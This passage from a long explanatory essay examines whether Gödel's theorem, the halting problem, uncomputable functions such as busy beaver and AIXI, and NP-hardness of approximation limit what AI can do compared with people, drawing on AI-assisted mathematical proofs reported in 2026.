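3. F′ is therefore consistent, and its Gödel sentence is true.
4. The mathematician has now derived that Gödel sentence from the supposition that she is F. But F′ already contains everything she can derive from this supposition, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
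5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem lies in assuming that the mathematician knows she is sound, meaning that all her firm conclusions are true. This assumption leads to a contradiction even without any mention of machines. Let S be the sentence "I will never firmly establish S". The mathematician reasons that if she ever firmly established S, it would be true because she is sound, and then she would not have established it. So she concludes that she will never firmly establish S. But that conclusion is S itself, so she has just established it. Anyone who claims to know they are sound faces this paradox, whether or not their mind is a computer.

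Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a related criticism in 1998. They argued that Gödel's theorem is compatible with the mind being a computer, and that Penrose shifts between exact and loose senses of his key terms. "Sound" seems to be one such term. It has an exact meaning for a formal system, whose theorems form a definite set, but it is much less clear which statements a living mathematician "could firmly establish", given unlimited time and no lapses of attention.

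Penrose had answered several critics in 1996. He accepted that mathematicians make mistakes but held that they can correct them, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle. This makes the argument about an idealised mathematician, whereas real brains have limited time and memory. He also replied that he needs soundness only for statements that a particular calculation never ends. This restriction blocks the paradox about S, which is not obviously such a statement. But Penrose's contradiction still comes from two assumptions, that the mathematician is F and that she knows she is sound, and logic does not determine which is false.

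### A program nobody could recognise

Gödel thought his theorems left open the possibility that a machine could equal human mathematical intuition, provided nobody could prove that it did. In 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a similar conclusion from Lucas's argument, that perhaps each person is a Turing machine but cannot find out which one.

Penrose finds this implausible. He argues that natural selection favoured our ancestors for hunting and cooperating, not for carrying an unknowable algorithm that is right about abstract mathematics. He also argues that if engineers instead used a learning procedure to produce a mathematical robot, they would know the procedure, and so could the robot. But general reasoning that evolved for practical purposes might extend to mathematics without being perfectly sound. Knowing how a system learned also does not establish that what it learned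 is sound. For example, the developers of a large language model know its training method in detail but cannot use this knowledge to determine which of its future answers will be right.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel claimed only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within arithmetic, or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both. If the mind is equivalent to a sound formal system, the system's Gödel sentence is one of these problems. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines but did not think he had proved it. Lucas and Penrose in effect claim to rule out the alternative, but nothing in mathematics guarantees that people can solve every problem, and I. J. Good's objection suggests why ruling out the alternative is difficult.

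### Whether people can solve the halting problem

If people could always tell whether a program halts, they could do something that computers provably cannot. A good test case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, states informally that the number of primes up to n differs by at most roughly √n from what one would expect if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime.

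In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias published an equivalent statement that a simple program can test. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the divisors of n, and let H be 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every n,

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln(H)

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so 12 passes. A program can test 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halt if it finds a number that fails. The program halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

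Until the hypothesis was proved, nobody knew whether this program would halt. Neither reading its few lines of code nor running it settled the question. Mathematicians have known since November 2026 that it runs forever, because a mathematician and an AI system together found a proof, which computers checked. People decide whether programs halt by finding proofs, and they fail when they cannot find one.

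The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2006 that people can nevertheless compute things that computers can't. They used the "busy beaver" function, which gives the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n internal states can print on a blank tape before halting. No program can compute this function for every n, because that would require knowing which machines halt. People had worked out its values up to n = 4. Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that if people can work out the value for n, they can eventually work it out for n + 1, which would mean they can work it out for every n.

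There is little reason to believe this assumption. An online collaboration settled the busy beaver value for n = 5 in 2024, with much help from computer programs. Researchers have also designed a Turing machine with fewer than 1,000 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. To find the busy beaver value for that many states, people would have to settle whether these axioms are consistent. If they are, their consistency cannot be proved from the axioms alone.

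According to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, the computer scientist Winston Ewert accepts that human thought is computational but argues from the halting problem that an algorithm can only create algorithms less sophisticated than itself. If so, AI could never surpass its human makers, and the human mind would need a maker greater than itself.

The halting problem does not imply Ewert's claim. A very short program can write out every possible program, including those more sophisticated than itself, although it cannot tell which ones they are. Ewert's claim somewhat resembles the theorem that a program without input cannot print a text whose shortest possible description is much longer than the program. But learning programs receive input, often a great deal of it. The theorem also limits description length rather than ability, and a program can exceed its makers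 in ability, as Stockfish does at chess.

### Penrose's appeal to quantum gravity

If human insight is uncomputable, something uncomputable must happen in the brain. Since known physics appears to be computable, Penrose looks for it in physics not yet worked out. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, such as a combination of being in two places, but anyone who measures it finds it in only one. Penrose proposes that gravity causes this change, known as collapse. He estimates that a superposition lasts about ħ/E, where E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of matter. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that the superpositions relevant to thought occur in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons.

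The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the warm surroundings would destroy a superposition in a microtubule within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues used different assumptions and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still shorter than a neuron's firing time. In 2020, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported that they had searched for the faint radiation predicted by the simplest model of gravitational collapse and had not found it. This counts against that model but not necessarily against Penrose's own, which may not predict the radiation.

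In a 2024 experiment, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This is some evidence that microtubules play a part in consciousness, but it does not show that they did anything quantum, let alone uncomputable. Penrose has never given an uncomputable rule for collapse, and in standard quantum theory the outcomes are random, which would not help anyone recognise a true statement. Even if he is right, engineers might one day build devices that use the same process, as he accepts.

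### The AI proofs of 2026

Much of the appeal of Lucas and Penrose's position comes from the impression that computers follow rules while mathematicians understand. That was easier to believe before 2026. According to De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May, and in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The announcement started a heated dispute about how much credit belonged to human mathematicians. In October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open questions.

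The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checking programs accept it.

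Accounts differ on how much of the insight was Claude's. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore better evidence about what people and AI can do together than about what AI can do alone. The 377 results OpenAI released in October are more informative about AI alone, because most of them reportedly came from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

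De Toffoli and Duede object that a real proof must give people understanding, and that the AI proofs do not. They have a point about the Riemann proof, which Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary prose. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to extract its ideas. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Lucas and Penrose's claim was also about the ability to establish truths, not to explain them to others.

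These results count heavily against the idea that computers lack mathematical insight, at least if insight is whatever enables mathematicians to find difficult proofs. They do not affect Lucas's formal argument, which is about the one sentence that a given machine cannot prove. In principle, a computer can find a proof of any provable theorem by generating every possible text in order of length and checking whether each one is a valid proof. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof uses only three standard axioms beyond the basic rules of the language. A blind search would therefore have found a proof eventually, and Lucas never denied that a machine could prove any particular theorem of this kind.

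In practice, blind search is hopeless. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10²⁰⁰ texts of only 100 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system that finds long proofs must be very good at judging which steps are worth trying, and that is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight.

Dean and Naibo (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* why finding proofs remains hard for both people and computers. They treat finding proofs as the problem of deciding whether any given statement follows from the accepted axioms of mathematics. As with the halting problem, no algorithm works in every case, and nobody can set a limit in advance on how long to search for a proof.

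Dean and Naibo also argued that successes of AI did not count against this difficulty. The examples they examined came from refined brute-force search and involved logically simple statements that a single finite example can establish. This part of their argument is weaker now. They list the Riemann hypothesis among the substantial open questions, and in Lagarias's form it is a claim about every whole number, which no finite number of successful tests could establish. Their more basic point still holds, because a proof of one hard theorem is not a method for proving all of them. But human mathematicians have no such method either, so the difficulty of finding proofs does not show that they have an ability computers lack.

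## How an uncomputable function can still be approximated

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that no program has exactly the mathematical insight that people have, a program might still come close. The argument that AI can do only limited harm needs a stronger premise, that computers cannot match some human ability even approximately. That premise does not follow from the ability being uncomputable, because programs can approximate some uncomputable functions.

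### What counts as an approximation

One standard for approximation is that a program's answer must be within a chosen margin, such as 0.01, of the right one. If a function's values are real numbers, a program that can do this for every margin counts as computing the function, since nobody could write out all the digits of a number like π. If such a function is uncomputable, no single program can meet every margin, but a program may still meet some of them.

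Approximation in the limit is a weaker standard. A function is limit-computable if a program's successive guesses eventually settle on the right value, though nobody can tell when this has happened. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, liken such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer.

A program can also be right on most inputs and give a wrong answer or no answer on the rest. "Most" usually means a share that approaches 100% as the inputs get longer.

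### Guessing whether a program halts

No program solves the halting problem, but a simple one solves it in the limit. It guesses that a given program never halts, runs that program, and changes the guess to "halts" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But a guess of "never halts" may be final or may change after another trillion steps, and a program that could always tell which would solve the halting problem.

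For the halting problem, staying within a stated error is either trivial or impossible. If 1 stands for "halts" and 0 for "never halts", an estimate of 0.5 is always within 0.5 of the correct value but gives no information about whether a program halts. No program can guarantee a smaller error, because rounding its estimates would solve the halting problem, which is uncomputable.

Whether a program can solve the halting problem in most cases depends on how programs are written down. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, considered Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand end. In a randomly chosen program with many states, almost every early step leads to a state the machine has not been in before, and the instructions for that state are as likely to move the head left as right. The head therefore takes a random walk starting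 at the end of the tape, and such a walk eventually steps off the end, which stops the computation before the program has officially halted. As the number of states grows, the share of programs that fall off before repeating a state approaches 100%. Running a program for as many steps as it has states is enough to tell whether it is one of these.

The method does not work on a tape that is infinite in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call it unsatisfactory that the result depends on such a detail. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, studied programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any given other language. In these languages, every method of deciding whether programs halt, even one that uses random numbers, fails on a share of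 programs that does not shrink to zero as the programs get longer.

Being right on most inputs does not imply being right in the limit either. No program can decide, even in the limit, whether a given program halts on only finitely many inputs. But Hamkins and Miasnikov showed that this question is also easy to answer for almost every program on a one-ended tape, because a program that soon falls off the end never reads the rest of a long input.

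Almost all of these programs are useless, however, so a method's accuracy across all possible programs can be much higher or lower than its accuracy on the useful ones. A method that is right about 99% of all possible programs could be wrong about every program anyone would want to write. To judge whether a machine matches a human ability, we would want to know how well it does on the cases people encounter.

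### The Busy Beaver function

Bringsjord and colleagues based their argument on a Busy Beaver function that counts printed 1s. A closely related version, S(n), is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape.

S(n) is limit-computable. A program can run all the n-state machines side by side and keep reporting the longest run among those that have halted so far. There are only finitely many such machines, so the estimate eventually reaches S(n) and stays there.

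But no program can calculate an upper limit on S(n) for every n. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for that many steps, because a machine that had not halted by then never would. So no program can always estimate S(n) to within a factor of two, or even a million, because multiplying the estimate by that factor would give an upper limit. S(n) grows faster than any function a program can compute.

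The known values are S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21, S(4) = 107 and S(5) = 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine with the longest run in 1989. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this machine held the record, but the online collaboration of 2024 did. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the computer-checked proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines. General methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 settles into a loop only after more than 10⁵¹ steps.

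Nobody knows the value of S(6). According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the best lower limit is S(6) > 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)), where 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. For example, 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰.

In August 2026 there were still 1,094 six-state machines that nobody had shown either to halt or to run forever, report Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*. One of them, nicknamed Antihydra, follows simple rules for a counter, which starts at 0, and a number b, which starts at 4:

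- If b is even, add 2 to the counter and replace b with 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and the counter is above 0, subtract 1 from the counter and replace b with (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd and the counter is at 0, halt.

The values of b begin 4, 8, 14, 23, 36. If odd and even values are about equally common, the counter rises by half a point per turn on average, so Antihydra almost certainly never halts, but nobody has proved this. Dos Santos and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that found and proved similar rules for eleven other machines with no earlier documented analysis. The system did not determine whether those machines halt.

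Computers cannot approximate the Busy Beaver function in any useful sense, so it is the kind of function the argument's opening premise needs. But there is no sign that people can approximate it any better.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Some other uncomputable functions describe ideal ways of learning and acting. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal method, now called Solomonoff induction, for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. It gives every program that might be producing the sequence a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more. The probability M(x) that a sequence begins with the symbols x is the sum of the weights of all the programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). After 010101,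 for example, short programs that print 01 over and over have most of the weight, so the method predicts a 0.

Solomonoff induction learns quickly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem about its errors on data from any computable source. If a predictor that already knows the source makes E errors, Solomonoff induction should make only about E plus a multiple of √E.

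Leike and Hutter also give a short proof that Solomonoff's method is uncomputable. If a program could compute its predictions, another program could use them to produce a sequence by always choosing the opposite of what the method considers more likely. The method would be wrong about this sequence forever, but it learns to predict any sequence that a program produces, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every computable predictor, so no program can learn to predict every sequence that programs can produce.

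The predictions are limit-computable, though. A program can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one as soon as its output begins with x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can go up and down before it settles. Leike and Hutter proved that one variant of the method is not limit-computable, at least for some choices of programming language. This variant leaves out programs that stop printing after finitely many symbols, so computing it would require knowing which programs print forever.

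In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not computable. Their proof uses an environment that gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward at every step once it does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, and AIXI would eventually learn that departing from its own behaviour brings reward. It would then have to act differently from AIXI, which is a contradiction.

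Leike and Hutter also found that the standard version of AIXI, which plans for an unlimited future, is not even limit-computable for some choices of programming language. One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, a program may never be able to establish that they are equal. The other is that the standard definition counts rewards only in futures that continue forever, and it is hard to tell which futures those are. Leike and Hutter removed both obstacles by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and by counting rewards even if the environment later ends. The resulting agent is limit-computable, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

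Uncomputability therefore comes in degrees. Someone who argues that computers cannot approximate an ability because it is uncomputable would have to show that the ability is more like the standard AIXI than the modified one. Lucas and Penrose do not try to show this.

Limit-computability is a weak guarantee, however, because the guesses could take longer than the age of the universe to settle. Practical designs have to give up much of the ideal. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, published a scaled-down AIXI that learned simple games such as a version of Pac-Man. It replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models and sampled possible futures instead of searching all of them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's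 ideal. They concede that this theory is not the main driver of modern AI, so modern AI's success is not strong evidence that the theory is a good guide.

### Every human life is a finite list

The claim that a human ability is uncomputable has a more basic problem, which is that only a function with infinitely many inputs can be uncomputable. Any finite list of inputs and outputs is computable, because a program can contain the list. Even S(6) is computable in this sense, since some program prints that number, although nobody knows which program it is. Leike and Hutter make a similar point about AIXI. For any fixed lifetime, the best way to act is a finite list and therefore computable, but no single program can work out the list for every lifetime.

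Aaronson's table of conversations relies on this fact, and *Consciousness Is Finite (But I Don't Mind)*, an essay on Aaronson's website, extends the reasoning to a whole life. Suppose that at any moment a brain can receive at most A different inputs and produce at most B different outputs. If there are K moments in a second and a life lasts at most T seconds, there are at most (AB)ᴷᵀ possible lives. The essay sets both K and T at a generous 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the number of possible lives is still finite. So a finite table could list what a particular person would do after every possible history of inputs. If people's choices are partly random, the table could list probabilities to any chosen accuracy.

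A defender of uncomputability can reply that this does not address Penrose's argument, which is about an idealised mathematician. Similarly, a pocket calculator will only ever do finitely many sums, but it still makes sense to say that it performs addition, which covers infinitely many cases.

This is a fair reply, but a record of what real people do could not establish such a claim by itself, because any finite record fits some computable function. Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to extend Turing's test to conversations of unlimited length, since human conversational capacity is finite. A machine competing with real people would only have to match what they can do in a limited time.

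The existence of a finite table implies very little about what is possible in practice. Suppose a person lives for 100 years, with a thousand moments in each second and only two possible inputs at each moment. The number of rows in the table would have nearly a trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Nobody could learn the table from data either, because each person lives through only one of these histories and leaves no record of what they would have done in the others.

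*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) dismisses such tables as irrelevant to the philosophy of mind because they store answers instead of working them out. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) argues from their size that the mind must work in a way that takes far less space, since people hold conversations with brains far too small for such a table. This argument does not show whether a computer could work in as little space, or how long it would take to run.

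## Problems that take too long to solve, exactly or nearly

Any ability that covers only finitely many cases is computable, so for real people and machines, computation time is a more serious limit than computability. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP, that is, unless a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Accepting a solution slightly worse than the best one removes almost all of the difficulty for some NP-hard problems, but for others, finding a near-best solution is also NP-hard.

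### How near one can get

A method's approximation ratio is the share of the best possible score that it guarantees on every input. A method with a ratio of 0.9 always scores at least 90% of the best possible score.

Packing a rucksack as well as possible is an NP-hard problem, but a nearly optimal packing is easy to find. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. With 60 items there are about 10¹⁸ possible selections. A program can limit how many it has to consider by rounding each value down to a multiple of some small unit. Many selections then have the same total value, so the program can go through the items one by one and store only the lightest selection for each total. If the unit is 1% of the most valuable item's value, divided by the number of items, the result is worth at least 99% of the best possible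 total. For 60 items, the program has to keep track of at most 360,000 totals. Halving the maximum error roughly doubles the running time.

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If the distances can be any positive numbers, even finding a trip at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest is NP-hard. A method that always found one could also decide whether some round trip on a subway network visits each of the n stations exactly once, which is NP-hard. We would set the distance between neighbouring stations to 1 and all other distances to more than 1,000n. If a round trip that only moves between neighbours exists, its length is n, and the method must find such a trip because any other would be longer than 1,000n. The same argument works for any fixed factor in place of 1,000.

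This construction needs distances that no map could have, because on a map, going from one city to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. For cities on a flat map with straight-line distances, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found polynomial-time methods in the 1990s that find a trip within any chosen percentage of the shortest. How hard a problem is to approximate can therefore depend heavily on which inputs are allowed.

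### MAX-3SAT and the 7/8 barrier

Some problems fall between these extremes. They are easy to approximate up to a certain ratio and NP-hard to approximate beyond it. In 3SAT, the input is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each about three different variables. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. MAX-3SAT, the task of satisfying as many clauses as possible, is one such problem.

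Setting the variables at random satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three of its parts fail, which has a chance of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. A program can guarantee at least this share by setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that would leave more clauses satisfied on average if the remaining variables were random.

In 1997 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that doing better than 7/8 in general is NP-hard. For any margin, however small, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from lists in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 of the clauses plus that margin. If a list has a million clauses that can all be satisfied at once, guessing will satisfy about 875,000 of them. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 880,000 for every such list.

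An ordinary NP-hardness proof would show only that it is hard to distinguish a list of clauses that some assignment satisfies completely from one where at least one clause must fail. It would not show that near-solutions are hard to find, since a near-solution can miss one clause in a million. Håstad built on the PCP theorem of 1992, which gives a way to rewrite any proof so that a mistake anywhere in it affects a large share of the text. A checker can then probably catch the mistake by reading a few symbols at random. Applied to 3SAT, this method translates a list where at least one clause must fail into a list where many must fail. Near-solutions are hard to find when such a translation exists.

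### Max-Cut and the Unique Games Conjecture

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, for example, the best division puts two of the three links between the groups. A random division puts half the links between the groups on average in any network.

Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method in 1995. It gives each point an arrow in a space of many dimensions, with the arrows of linked points pushed apart. Each link scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between its two arrows, and a computer can find arrows with essentially the highest total score in polynomial time. The highest total is at least the number of links cut by the best division, because any division can be represented by pointing one group's arrows in one direction and the other group's in the opposite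 direction. The method then slices the space in half at random and groups the points by the side their arrows are on. The slice separates two arrows with probability θ/π, which is always at least about 0.878 times the link's score, so on average the method cuts at least 0.878 times as many links as the best division.

Håstad's work implied that beating 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. Whether a fast method could beat 0.878 depended on a conjecture that Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as roughly the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation would do.

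A unique game has variables that each take one of k colours, and constraints that each link two variables so that the colour of either determines the colour the other must have. If some colouring satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find one by choosing a colour for one variable, following the consequences and trying another colour if they clash. Khot's Unique Games Conjecture states that for any small margin, such as 1%, with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some colouring satisfies 99% of the constraints from games where none satisfies more than 1%. Khot and three colleagues showed in the 2000s that, if the conjecture is true, achieving an approximation ratio better than 0.878 for Max-Cut is NP-hard.

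Many specialists doubted the conjecture. Aaronson, in *Subhash Khot’s prizewinning research*, mentioned that unique games might be hard without being NP-hard. In 2018, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra got about halfway to proving the conjecture. According to *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018), their work implied that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some colouring satisfies nearly half the constraints from games where no colouring satisfies more than a tiny share.

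OpenAI released an AI proof of the full conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version that a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called the AI proof's central construction "some alien craziness" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). OpenAI also released proofs of the conjecture's main consequences, including the one for Max-Cut, that do not use the conjecture.

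0.878 is now the best ratio that a polynomial-time method can guarantee for Max-Cut, unless P = NP. The same kind of method is the best possible for a large family of other constraint problems. These limits used to depend on a second assumption as well. Removing it makes little practical difference, because nobody had a fast method with a better guarantee.

### P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

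The remaining assumption is that P ≠ NP, and the 7/8 limit for MAX-3SAT depends on it too. Ruling out fast methods that use random numbers requires a slightly stronger assumption, which most specialists also accept.

P versus NP was still open on 28 November 2026. That day, Basu and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that even a proof of P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released proofs of an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, which concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate certain formulas. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% in October, when AI refuted a stronger conjecture.

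The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that every method for solving 3SAT with n variables takes at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still allow a method that takes only 2^√n steps. Hundreds of papers have used the hypothesis to argue that particular problems take exponential time. For example, *Subexponential Algorithms for Unique Games and Related Problems* cites a result that, if the hypothesis holds, it takes nearly exponential time to guarantee a solution to MAX-3SAT that satisfies more than 7/8 as many clauses as the best one.

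*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis with methods whose running time has an exponent of at most a constant times n × log log n/√(log n). As n grows, this exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero, which the hypothesis ruled out. The refutation has held up, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites a more elementary refutation that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published in November.

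But the exponent shrinks so slowly that the new methods only help on inputs larger than any computer could ever store, so they have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that improved versions of Anthropic's approach would gain nothing below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

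Most of the limits derived from the hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replace the hypothesis with a conjecture from 1990, which implies that no method can solve 3SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new methods do not contradict this conjecture. If the conjecture is true, getting within some fixed percentage of the best solution to MAX-3SAT still takes nearly exponential time.

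The refutation is a warning against treating widely held conjectures as facts. But it did not make any NP-hard problem tractable, and the arguments about human thought below rely only on NP-hardness.

### Worst cases and real cases

A method with a poor guarantee can still do very well on the inputs people give it. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an online essay, gives the travelling-salesman problem as an example. Researchers have found the shortest trip through 85,900 points, although the number of possible trips has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007 they had also found a trip through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest.

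They could know this without knowing the shortest trip, because a program can ignore some of the rules for a round trip and solve an easier problem. No round trip can be shorter than the answer to this easier problem, so comparing that answer with the best trip found so far limits how much longer that trip can be than the shortest one. This guarantee applies only to that particular map, but it can be much better than any guarantee that holds for all maps.

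In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size takes exponential time, whether or not P = NP. Yet Stockfish plays far better than any person on the ordinary board. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about how the time for perfect play grows as boards get larger, and Stockfish plays imperfectly on a board of fixed size.

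Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. In an idealised model, a protein is a string of beads on a grid, some of which avoid water, and the task is to find the fold with the most contacts between water-avoiding beads. Researchers proved in 1998 that finding this fold is NP-hard. But in 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in an international test about as accurately as laboratory measurements.

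AlphaFold predicts protein structures without solving the NP-hard problem. It learned from many thousands of known structures and from comparisons between related proteins. The proteins it has to predict are also unusual, because evolution favours chains that fold quickly and reliably. If a chain's best fold were extremely hard to find, the molecule itself would probably get stuck in some other shape. The hardness proof covers every possible string of beads, but biologists mostly want to know about the ones that can fold in nature.

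However, practical success is not universal. Encryption depends on problems that are hard for nearly every key people generate. Basu and Sabin note that AI has not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption. The question for any human ability is therefore whether the cases people deal with are more like maps or encryption keys.

### The tractable cognition thesis

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij used tractability as a test for theories of the mind. Her 2008 paper *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* argues that human cognitive abilities must be tractable. People recognise faces and understand sentences in well under a second, using a brain of limited size and speed. A theory that says they do this by solving a problem that would take centuries must be wrong, or at least incomplete.

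The brain's many neurons do not remove this limit. Even if all 86 billion of them worked on a problem in parallel, each as fast as a whole computer, an exponential method could handle only about 36 more symbols of input than a single computer could in the same time.

Many theorists took "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time. Van Rooij argued that this is too strict, because a problem can be NP-hard in general but easy whenever some feature of the input is small. Suppose a host has 1,000 possible guests and wants to leave out at most 10 so that no two people who quarrel both attend. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 people. But at least one person in each quarrelling pair has to be left out, so the host can pick a pair, try leaving out each person in turn, and repeat this for the pairs that remain. After 10 rounds there are at most 1,024 possibilities to check. The time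 grows exponentially with the number of people left out, but only in proportion to the length of the list of quarrels. Van Rooij proposed that human abilities are "fixed-parameter tractable" in this sense, with the exponential growth depending only on features that are small in everyday life.

Growth rates matter even if human thought only ever deals with inputs of limited size, unless the limits are very low. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps becomes infeasible long before n reaches the thousands of beliefs a person holds or words they know.

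Another objection is that a theory should not have to explain how people solve the worst cases, because they may fail on them. This is true, but it supports van Rooij's position more than it weakens it. If people succeed only on certain inputs, a theory that says they can solve the general problem is wrong about their ability. A better theory would specify which inputs they can handle and why those are easier.

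Experiments with the travelling-salesman problem are consistent with this. Given a few dozen dots on a page, people quickly draw a round trip that is usually only a few per cent longer than the shortest. They use shortcuts that work well on flat maps rather than solving the NP-hard problem exactly. The best computer programs find shorter trips than people do.

### Why approximation may not rescue Bayesian models

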